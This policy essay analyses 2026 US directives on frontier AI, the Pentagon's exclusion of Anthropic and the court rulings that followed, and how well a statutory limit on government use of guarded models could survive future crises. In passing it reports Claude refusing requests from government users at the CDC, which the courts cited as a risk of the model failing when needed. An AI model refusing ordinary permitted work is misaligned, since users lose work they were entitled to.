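President Trump signed two directives in June 2026 that deal with both the protection of frontier models and government access to them. An executive order of 2 June sets up government testing of models that are unusually good at hacking. NSPM-11, signed three days later, sets out how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. AI developers therefore have some published rules to rely on, whereas the telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages for thirty years on officials' private assurances.

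### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump gave the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The White House text lists threat intelligence, personnel vetting, joint red-team exercises, security research that companies cannot do alone, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. It singles out distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy much of the model's ability this way without access to the weights. On 8 September the NSA (2026) and other agencies publicly warned that companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models. Developers could benefit from that warning without giving the NSA access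 to anything.

The clauses on access are broader. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The same four officials had until 3 October to start exchanges of AI data and models that agencies could reach from several separate secure networks. Trump probably meant these exchanges for models that an agency had bought or built, but the memorandum does not limit them to those models. It also has no clause on whether an agency that obtained a model while protecting it may run the model for its own work.

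A third group of clauses requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can prevent the use of an AI system that troops rely on, or disable, degrade or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a model that stops working mid-operation could get people killed. But the wording may cover more than remote off switches. A company that can sue over a forbidden use arguably has some ability to prevent that use, so an agency could cite the clause to refuse any contractual limit on use. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz similarly describes the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

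Agency heads may keep such a company under contract for up to a year if national security requires it, and they must report each waiver to the White House. The permitted reasons include testing and sharing threat intelligence, so the drafters seem to have expected that ending a contract might also end some of the company's help against theft. A firewall would give a developer the same protection whatever it decided about government use.

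| Subject | What agencies must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Form partnerships with willing companies to secure their models | Whether an agency may use a model it reaches this way |
| Access | Make frontier models broadly available without delay | What terms a developer may set |
| Vendor control | Ensure that no company can disable or alter a system troops depend on | Whether a contractual use limit counts as preventing use |
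| Surveillance | Avoid "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Who decides what is lawful |

### A surveillance ban that moves with the law

The memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. Suppose an analyst wants to run a model over the messages collected under Section 702 and build a profile of every American who appears in them. The memorandum forbids this only if the law does. If Congress, the FISA Court or the Justice Department's lawyers later decide that it is lawful, the memorandum will allow it without being amended.

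What a ban on "unauthorized" surveillance forbids depends on the government's own rules. An NSA analyst who searched the Section 702 data for Americans would have broken such a ban in 2010 but not in 2012, because the FISA Court had approved looser rules in between. The ban would also have done nothing about President Bush's secret wiretapping while officials accepted John Yoo's opinion that the program was legal. The word "unauthorized" adds little protection, since the people who authorize surveillance mostly work for the president.

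Existing law also leaves a good deal of surveillance unrestricted. For example, agencies can buy records about Americans from commercial data brokers. Analysts can read only a limited number of these records, but a model could combine millions of them into a profile of each person. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

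A ban that follows the law has some advantages. It would tighten automatically if Congress required a warrant for searches about Americans, and it leaves the limits to members of Congress, whom voters can remove, unlike the heads of AI companies. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the rules, which may deter some of them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, dismisses these assurances as "lip service". That is harsh on the accountability clause but fair on the ban, which only gives Americans protections they already have under other laws.

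### What Trump kept and dropped from the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, also pressed agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American developers from foreign spies. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the new text, although the White House complained that Biden had burdened AI adoption. Both presidents wanted human commanders to answer for what AI systems do. Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Horowitz says officials had already expected.

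The biggest addition is the bar on vendors disabling military systems, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The changes to testing may matter as much for a firewall. Nguyen explains that Biden sent frontier models to a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing and pressed for shared international norms. Under Trump, the security agencies build their own tests and make reliability a condition of the contract, which gives the agencies that want to use the models more say in judging them.

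Trump also rescinded the "associated guidance" to the 2024 memorandum, which presumably includes a companion framework that banned specific uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, rely solely on biometric data to infer a person's religion or political identity, or remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Some of the framework's other bans covered only "unlawful" conduct and had the same weakness as the new one. But a ban that describes the forbidden act stays in place when other laws change, unless a president withdraws it, as happened here after about nineteen months.

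Officials had until 3 September to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex to the memorandum. They may have restored some of the named bans, but if those bans are in the annex, a developer could not cite them and the public could not tell when they changed.

### Testing under the executive order of 2 June

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect American networks, had 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the national cyber director's office and others. Developers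 can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House has told developers that the program will leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that Trump expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or permits for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points out how much machinery it builds around the NSA's tests and the pre-release review period. A developer that hopes for federal contracts, or wants the NSA's help against Chinese hackers, may find it hard to decline.

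The order also serves both purposes that a firewall would separate. Its stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and testers need access to the same models that spies want to steal.

Testing a model for hacking ability can easily become using it. To learn whether a model can find unknown software flaws, testers have to let it look for some. If it finds a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses, the testing agency could exploit that flaw, even if that wasn't the test's purpose. The government already has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying, but that process is set by policy, not statute. A firewall that allowed testing would need a rule on what happens to the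 results.

Meanwhile, the public may be learning less from civilian tests. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, more of what the government knows about these models would come from the NSA's classified results, which outsiders could not check.

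### What access the NSA already has

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made his remark about wanting access to "all the models" at an intelligence conference in late August. He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, Defense One reported. He promised that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Like the limit in NSPM-11, this one depends on what the law allows.

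The NSA's interest in AI goes well beyond protecting American systems. In September, Defense One reported that analysts will probably soon use AI to evaluate scattered information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. Small Wars Journal (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June to help it use the company's Mythos model for intelligence. It was unclear whether the agency was using Mythos to attack foreign networks.

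The same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to pull back its newest models. Defense One reported that the change could disrupt the NSA's work, and parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 until the administration lifted the restrictions. The NSA could probably have kept running the model if it had held its own copy of the weights, so at least some of its access seems to come through Anthropic, as a customer's would, and not through any role in guarding the company's models. There is no public evidence here of an agency exploiting security assistance.

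But the incentive to do so is growing. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If that is right, spies would badly want a copy, and so would an agency whose job includes breaking into other countries' systems.

### Whether any statute separates protection from use

NSPM-11 has no rule that separates the government's protection of a model from its use of that model, and it cites no statute that has one. The nearest existing law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share technical details of hacking attempts with the government. Federal agencies may use this information only for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting espionage. An agency could not use a company's warning about a break-in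 to build an ordinary tax case. Congress can therefore attach a use limit to security assistance, but this act does not govern what an agency does with a model it is helping to guard. Congress also let the act lapse in the autumn of 2025 before reviving it for a short time, and its use limits depend on the same kind of renewals as the sharing itself.

The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 would be an obvious place for a firewall. Nguyen urged Congress in June to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into the defence and intelligence bills, including the ban on unlawful surveillance, the revised rules on autonomous weapons, and money for independent testing. Even if Congress adopted all of his suggestions, no rule would stop an agency from using a model it guards. A separate Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which is a different problem. The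 defence bill is still unsettled in early December, so it is too early to say whether it will contain anything closer to a firewall. For now, a developer that wants to limit how the government uses its models must rely mainly on its contracts.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

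Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, and could not stop the Pentagon or shut the model off once it was running on military systems. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would have found out only through a leak or from a contractor who told it.

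In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop everything except its bans on letting Claude control lethal weapons on its own and on using it for mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first use and that the second could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. His officials objected that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

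The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions.

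Reports of that last threat are well founded, because they rest on an account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, that the government did not dispute in court. Hegseth never carried out the threat, and its legal basis was doubtful, but it still gave him leverage. Congress had passed the act to supply an army in Korea, and 75 years later an official could threaten to use it to get better terms in a software contract.

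Trump acted before the deadline ran out. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the Pentagon formally excluded the company under two laws. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in San Francisco, found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of 2 March, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

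### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The laws have similar purposes but define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious tampering, taking data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
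| Ruling on free speech | The government punished the company for its criticism | The government excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
| Outcome | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Congress had passed section 3252 in 2010 to protect military systems from hostile outsiders, and she held that a company openly insisting on its contract terms did not fit the statute's definition. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no proper chance to respond. The government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a hidden way into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other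 AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Lawfare, the government also worried that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its models. That worry has some basis, since testers cannot try every possible situation. But it applies to every supplier of AI models, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from someone else, as Lin stressed it was free to do.

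The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed the company's financial loss against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. His argument had three main steps:

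1. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. It is about what a supplier does to the product, whatever the supplier's motive.
2. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and training a model to refuse is a way of manipulating how it works.
3. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a system built on Claude would fail when troops needed it, and it excluded the company for that reason and not for its views on AI policy.

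He relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The evidence for both looks weaker in Lin's order. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the bans that the company did not object to that use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found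 it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

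National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the difference in wording explains much of the split between the courts, since "any person" plainly includes an American company. Even so, on balance, I think Henderson has the better reading of "manipulate", because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list and most readers would expect it to mean something similar.

 

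Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes its complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in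 three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader bans, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### What a developer can still do

Under Katsas's reasoning, a developer that limits use only through a contract cannot see whether the customer complies, but if it trains the model to refuse the forbidden use, the Pentagon can treat that training as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic faced both problems with Claude Gov, even though it had removed most of the restrictions that apply to its commercial customers.

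Winning in court would not have kept the two limits in place either. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Hours after the Pentagon said it was cutting ties, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. In a memo to staff that the news site *The Information* published, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's contract could not limit what the Pentagon did with OpenAI's models.

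The NSA's continued use of Mythos shows that a developer has some bargaining power when the government badly wants its model. The developer would lose much of that power if an agency held a copy of the model for safekeeping, because the agency would no longer need the developer's agreement to run it.

The dispute is weaker evidence for a ratchet than it may look. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon first asked for the limits to be removed while it was planning to offer Claude on a new military platform. It was not responding to an attack or a war. Officials wanted fewer restrictions on a tool that was becoming more useful to them, and Posner and Vermeule think this kind of gradual pressure explains more than emergencies do. An active conflict mattered later, when the D.C. Circuit cited it as a reason to leave the exclusion in place.

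## What the record predicts for a firewall

Anthropic could defend its two limits only through a contract, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company. A firewall would put a limit in a statute instead. Suppose Congress passed a simple one in 2027. An agency that obtained a model while helping to protect it could run the model only for that purpose. Agencies could still buy access from any developer willing to sell it.

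Nobody has tried a firewall law, so a prediction has to rest on what happened to limits on wiretaps, phone records and factory seizures, which are only loosely similar to it. Six conditions recurred when governments restored those limits. A seventh condition, how useful the power is, probably explains why Section 702 survived its exposure in 2013.

### The conditions for restoring a limit

Every restoration of limits involved public knowledge of how the power was used, and that looks unlikely here. Reporters learned that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, but many people at the company could have told them. If the agency ran a stored copy of a model on its own computers, only its own staff would know. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) also reported in August that the government and AI firms were working on secret safety measures. Reports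 to Congress would help a little, but by April the government had sent Congress four half-yearly reports on compliance with Section 702 without declassifying any of them, according to Banner and Backbone.

The crisis is also unlikely to have a visible end, which is another unfavourable condition for a firewall. Ackerman observed that wars between states end with a surrender, an armistice or a treaty that everyone can see, while a campaign against terrorists has no such moment. Competition with China over AI has none either. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts China about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Officials could cite a shrinking gap as a reason for urgency and a growing gap as proof that the emergency measures work. A visible end matters less than public knowledge, though, since Truman lost the steel mills during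 the Korean War.

One point in the firewall's favour is that a breach would hurt an organized party. The developer would lose control of its most valuable product, and it has the money to fight. Anthropic sued ten days after the president ordered agencies to stop using its models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found that public use of Claude surged after the dispute but that contractors became more cautious, so a company may gain some customers by resisting. But a developer mostly cares about its own consent. If the agency paid for the use, the developer might stop objecting, although the foreigners and Americans whose messages the model was reading would be no better off.

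It is unclear whether a court would hear the case, because the answer could depend on the firewall's exact wording, which nobody has drafted. The two Anthropic rulings came out differently partly because of a few words in two statutes. Congress could give developers an express right to sue. Even then, a developer would need evidence that the agency had run its model, and the government could claim that the evidence was a state secret. In 2021 an appeals court ended the Wikimedia Foundation's challenge to Section 702 collection on state-secrets grounds. Requiring the agency to notify the developer of every run would provide the evidence, but the government could still claim that it was a state secret.

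Any exception that Congress writes with an expiry date meets the condition that the limit returns if nobody acts, but one that the agency's lawyers create by reinterpreting the law does not, because their opinion lasts until someone withdraws it.

The government has less reason to misuse a guarded model if it can buy a similar one, so that condition is favourable. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. That supply can be interrupted, though, which gives an agency a good reason to keep a copy. Export controls cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June.

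A firewall is less likely to hold if the power it limits is useful. Officials defended Section 702 by pointing to how much of the president's daily briefing relied on it, and they could probably soon make the same argument for a frontier model.

Some of these conditions matter more than others, so the verdicts can't simply be tallied. Every past restoration involved both exposure and a substitute, but a firewall has only the substitute. Its chances depend mostly on whether Congress can find a way for outsiders to learn what the agency has done with the model.

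### One scenario, step by step

The events below are invented, but each way around the limit has a precedent. In this scenario, the law also lets the president lift the limit during a declared emergency.

Suppose a developer discovers that hackers have spent weeks inside its network and copied part of a model's weights. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt a stolen model to its own ends. The company therefore has good reason to ask for help at once. The NSA offers it the same day, and the company signs an agreement with a clause allowing use of the model "for national security purposes".

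An agency can get around the firewall by changing its contract with the company. The firewall doesn't restrict negotiated use, so the company's consent is valid even though it had little choice. The telegraph companies were in a similar position in 1945, when army officers asked them to keep handing over messages. An agency can also wait until a contract is up for renewal. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office that tells agencies to modify existing contracts, where practicable, before extending them. The memo concerns political bias and does not bind national security systems, but an agency could use the same timing to change a clause on use.

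Agency staff move into the developer's data centre and keep a backup of the weights at a government site. IAPS proposes a milder step, in which the NSA would extend its existing voluntary threat-detection programme to developers and to data centres that hold weights. A few months after the staff move in, the hackers return. The agency's lawyers decide that protecting the model includes finding out who is attacking it, and that the quickest way is to have the model read messages intercepted from suspected groups.

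This broader reading of purpose resembles the FISA Court's acceptance in 2006 that everyone's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The agency's staff would also have supporters outside the government. War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument that AI labs are more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary companies, and that light regulation does not match the risk. Someone who believes that will see little wrong with the agency staying and doing more.

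Eighteen months later, the United States is at war with the country behind the attacks. The president declares an emergency and lifts the limit. The developer has since finished a much better model and refuses to let the agency copy it, so the defence secretary uses the Defense Production Act to order the company to supply it.

The emergency exception is likely to last, since presidents have renewed the Iran emergency of 1979 every year with a short notice. The compulsory order is easier to fight. Hegseth threatened one in February 2026, and the public knew almost at once. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, covered the threat the day before his deadline. The developer could also go to court, as the steel companies did. But judges may hesitate during a war, and in April 2026 the D.C. Circuit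 cited the active conflict as a reason for leaving Anthropic's exclusion in place.

Analysts now want to run the model over all the messages the NSA holds, to look for saboteurs inside the United States. The government's lawyers doubt that the emergency exception will cover this after the war, so the administration asks Congress to add "foreign intelligence" to the purposes for which an agency may run a guarded model. Congress passes the change in the annual defence bill.

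That new statute would follow the pattern of 2007 and 2008, when Congress made lawful much of what the NSA had already been doing. Congress might also give the agency access to models more directly. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November 2026 that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, which could be extended by another 30, and could generally delay its release until the developer followed the agency's recommendations. Reviewing models for dangerous abilities is a reasonable aim, but a firewall that covered only models obtained through security assistance would not apply to models obtained under this bill.

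Nobody in this scenario decides to abolish the firewall, and each step is defensible on its own. But the company might refuse the first clause, or a lawyer inside the agency might object to the new reading, as Comey did in 2004. The last vote could easily fail, given that the House split 212 to 212 on a warrant rule for Section 702. The agency might also do all the analysis with a model it bought from another supplier. The firewall would then survive every step, but the agency would still be using a model to read the same people's messages, because a firewall protects developers from losing control of their models and protects others only indirectly.

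### The chance of surviving several crises

A simple calculation shows how much depends on restoring the limit afterwards. Let p be the chance that a crisis relaxes the limit, and q the chance that someone later reverses the relaxation. The limit is lost in a given crisis only if both things go wrong, which has a chance of p(1 − q). If crises are independent, the chance that the limit is still in force after n of them is:

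S = (1 − p(1 − q))^n

Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.4. Each crisis has a 50% chance of leaving the limit unchanged, a 20% chance of relaxing it temporarily and a 30% chance of relaxing it for good. The chance that the limit survives three crises is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If q is 0.8 instead, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

| Assumption | p | q | In force after 3 crises | In force after 6 crises |
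|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxations usually stay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Relaxations usually end | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Crises relax the limit half as often | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate them properly from a handful of cases that historians know about partly because of how they ended. The comparison is still useful. In this example, doubling the chance of reversal helps more than halving the chance of relaxation. It is probably also easier, because few legislators will resist a frightened public, but legislators can decide in advance what happens when the fear fades.

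The outcome of one crisis also affects the next. An agency that gets its way once knows whom to ask next time and has a legal opinion on file. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 while q stays at 0.4, the firewall's chance of surviving three crises falls from 0.34 to 0.26. But the country may also learn from its mistakes, as it did for a while after it put Japanese Americans in camps. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.3, the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.44.

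The formula also leaves out the chance that the firewall fails between crises. In 2011, the NSA gained permission to search Section 702 data for information about Americans without any new attack. If the firewall has a 2% chance of failing in each ordinary year, that risk alone lowers its chance of surviving 30 years to about 0.55, and the 0.73 in the table becomes 0.40.

Some of these outcomes count as survival even if the limit was relaxed for four years and the agency used the model as it liked until the limit was restored. With p, the chance that a crisis relaxes the limit, at 0.5, the chance that at least one of three crises does so is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.88, whether or not the limit is later restored.

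### Where AI differs from earlier cases

Temporarily relaxing limits is worse for AI models than for price ceilings, because an agency can keep the model weights after the limits return. Britain destroyed its second register of identity cards in February 2011 by shredding the hard drives. But a copy of the weights fits on a few disks, and if an agency promised that it had deleted every copy, the developer would have no good way to check.

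Using the models also takes little labor once an agency has access. Barnett Koven of the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services told the policy podcast ChinaTalk that a project to sort the State Department's cables, which number around 3,000 a day, took about six people six months. He thinks two people could now do the job as well or better in a matter of weeks. If that means four weeks, the work has fallen from 36 person-months to about two. His firm sells this kind of service and paid for the episode, so the estimate may be optimistic. Even a much smaller saving would matter, because the labor needed to read everything used to limit surveillance when the law did not. The government may soon have the computers too, since the White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a plan for high-security facilities that can run the next generation of models at scale.

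AI might also weaken the people who would restore the limit. A government that wants to do something illegal has always needed many people to go along with it, and some of them refuse, as Comey and the chief postal inspector did. If a model did most of the work, a few senior officials could run a secret surveillance program without needing the cooperation of people like them. In the worst case, those officials could use the model against the members of Congress, judges and reporters who might stop them. The FBI tried to ruin Martin Luther King with far cruder tools. This is speculation, and there is no sign that any American agency is doing it. But every restoration in the record depended on opponents who could still act, so a prediction based on that record assumes that future opponents will be able to act too.

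Ownership is another difference that favours the limit. People whose phone records the NSA collected had a weak claim to own them, while a developer's weights are plainly its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered trade secrets that a pesticide maker had given the government under a law that restricted their use. Congress later loosened the restriction, and the Court held that using the secrets beyond the original promise could be a taking of property, for which the government must pay. A firewall would make a similar promise to developers, so if a later Congress loosened it, the government might owe them compensation for models they had already handed over. Compensation would not stop the use, but it would make the cost visible, which officials who prefer hidden costs would dislike.

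A stored copy also goes out of date. If rivals are only seven or eight months behind, a model that an agency copied in an emergency will be unremarkable within a year or two, though it could still read intercepted messages. The agency would need the developer's help, or a new copy, to keep up.

Engineers may also be able to enforce part of the limit with hardware, whereas earlier limits on the use of information relied on people obeying rules. IAPS recommends more research on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted even from the owner of the machine. An agency could then store the weights but run them only if the developer supplied a key. The technology is unproven for this purpose, and it would have to withstand the NSA, which is very good at breaking into computer systems. IAPS asks only for a small pilot of secure hosting to test feasibility and cost.

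### Drafting choices and their record

Narrow purpose rules have a poor record on their own, though they are the obvious way to write a firewall. Judges and officials spent two decades arguing about "the purpose" of a wiretap. The NSA's lawyers stretched "relevant" to cover nearly everyone's calls, and analysts later found filters that worked like a "search" but were not called one. A rule limiting use to "protection" would be at least as easy to stretch. Congress could do better by listing the model runs it allows. For example, an agency might run the model only on test questions that the developer has approved, on a computer that is not connected to any intelligence database. The rules on tax returns are an encouraging precedent because Congress kept them for most ordinary crimes, even though it loosened them for terrorism cases after the September 11 attacks.

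Under a flat ban on funding, Congress would forbid agencies to spend any money running a model they had gained access to by guarding it. An inspector would only need to find out whether the agency had run the model, not why. The developer could still run any tests the agency wanted. In January 2011 Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to move prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, and it renewed the ban throughout the terms of Barack Obama and Joe Biden, who both wanted to close the prison. The ban held, but moving prisoners is probably harder to hide than running a model.

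Funding bans are less effective against secret activity. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff paid for the support with profits from secret arms sales to Iran and with donations from foreign governments, until a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales in 1986. Running a model already on a government computer would leave even less spending to conceal. Most funding bans also last only as long as the yearly spending bill that contains them, so Congress would have to write this one as permanent law if it is to last.

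If the security assistance had a sunset and the limit on government use were permanent, the officials who want to keep working inside the developer would have to seek renewal. This is better than a sunset on the limit, but the record suggests that Congress would renew the assistance almost automatically, as it has done more than 50 times with the Defense Production Act. When Section 702 expired, the intelligence agencies faced the loss of something they wanted, but a lapse in security assistance would mainly hurt the developer by leaving it exposed to thieves. Developers would therefore lobby for renewal alongside the agency.

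Congress would have to say exactly what stops on the expiry date. Banner and Backbone reports Elizabeth Goitein's argument that the government can extend its existing Section 702 approvals by applying for new ones, because the old ones last until the court rules. For a firewall, the law should require the agency to withdraw its staff and delete its copies on the day the assistance ends, even if applications are pending.

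The case for a written emergency exception is that a rigid limit is the most likely to be removed entirely. Ackerman respects people who would defend every right at all times but thinks they will lose. In a panic, he writes, "serious politicians will not hesitate before sacrificing rights", and voters will applaud them. The history of the intelligence wall supports his view, since the wall had grown rigid in practice before Congress weakened it in 2001. A firewall with no exception would face the same pressure the first time officials could plausibly say that it had led to deaths.

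The 1978 wiretapping law is evidence on the other side because it had an emergency exception. The government could tap phones without a court order for fifteen days after Congress declared war, to give Congress time to change the rules. In 2001 Congress authorized force without declaring war, and President Bush secretly bypassed the law. So an exception helps only if officials find it usable. An exception allowing a few weeks of defensive use in any serious cyberattack would be harder to dismiss than one that requires a declaration of war. Requiring a larger majority for each extension, as Ackerman proposes, would make each one harder to get, and legislators could learn what they were voting on from a log sent to the developer and to opposition members of the oversight committees.

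Some rigid limits have lasted without any exceptions. The rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons has survived every crisis since 1945, and the ban on moving Guantánamo detainees to the United States outlasted two presidents who opposed it. In both cases a breach would be obvious, and few people thought the rule was costing American lives. A breach of a ban on running a guarded model would be harder to detect, and more people would think the ban was costing lives.

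| Drafting choice | Broader reading of purpose | Emergency exception | Compulsory order | Changed contract | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose rule | Harder if the law lists permitted runs | No effect | No effect | No effect unless it overrides consent | No effect |
| Sunset on the assistance | Congress can correct it at renewal | Congress can end it at renewal | No effect | Ends with the assistance | The renewal bill gives it a vehicle |
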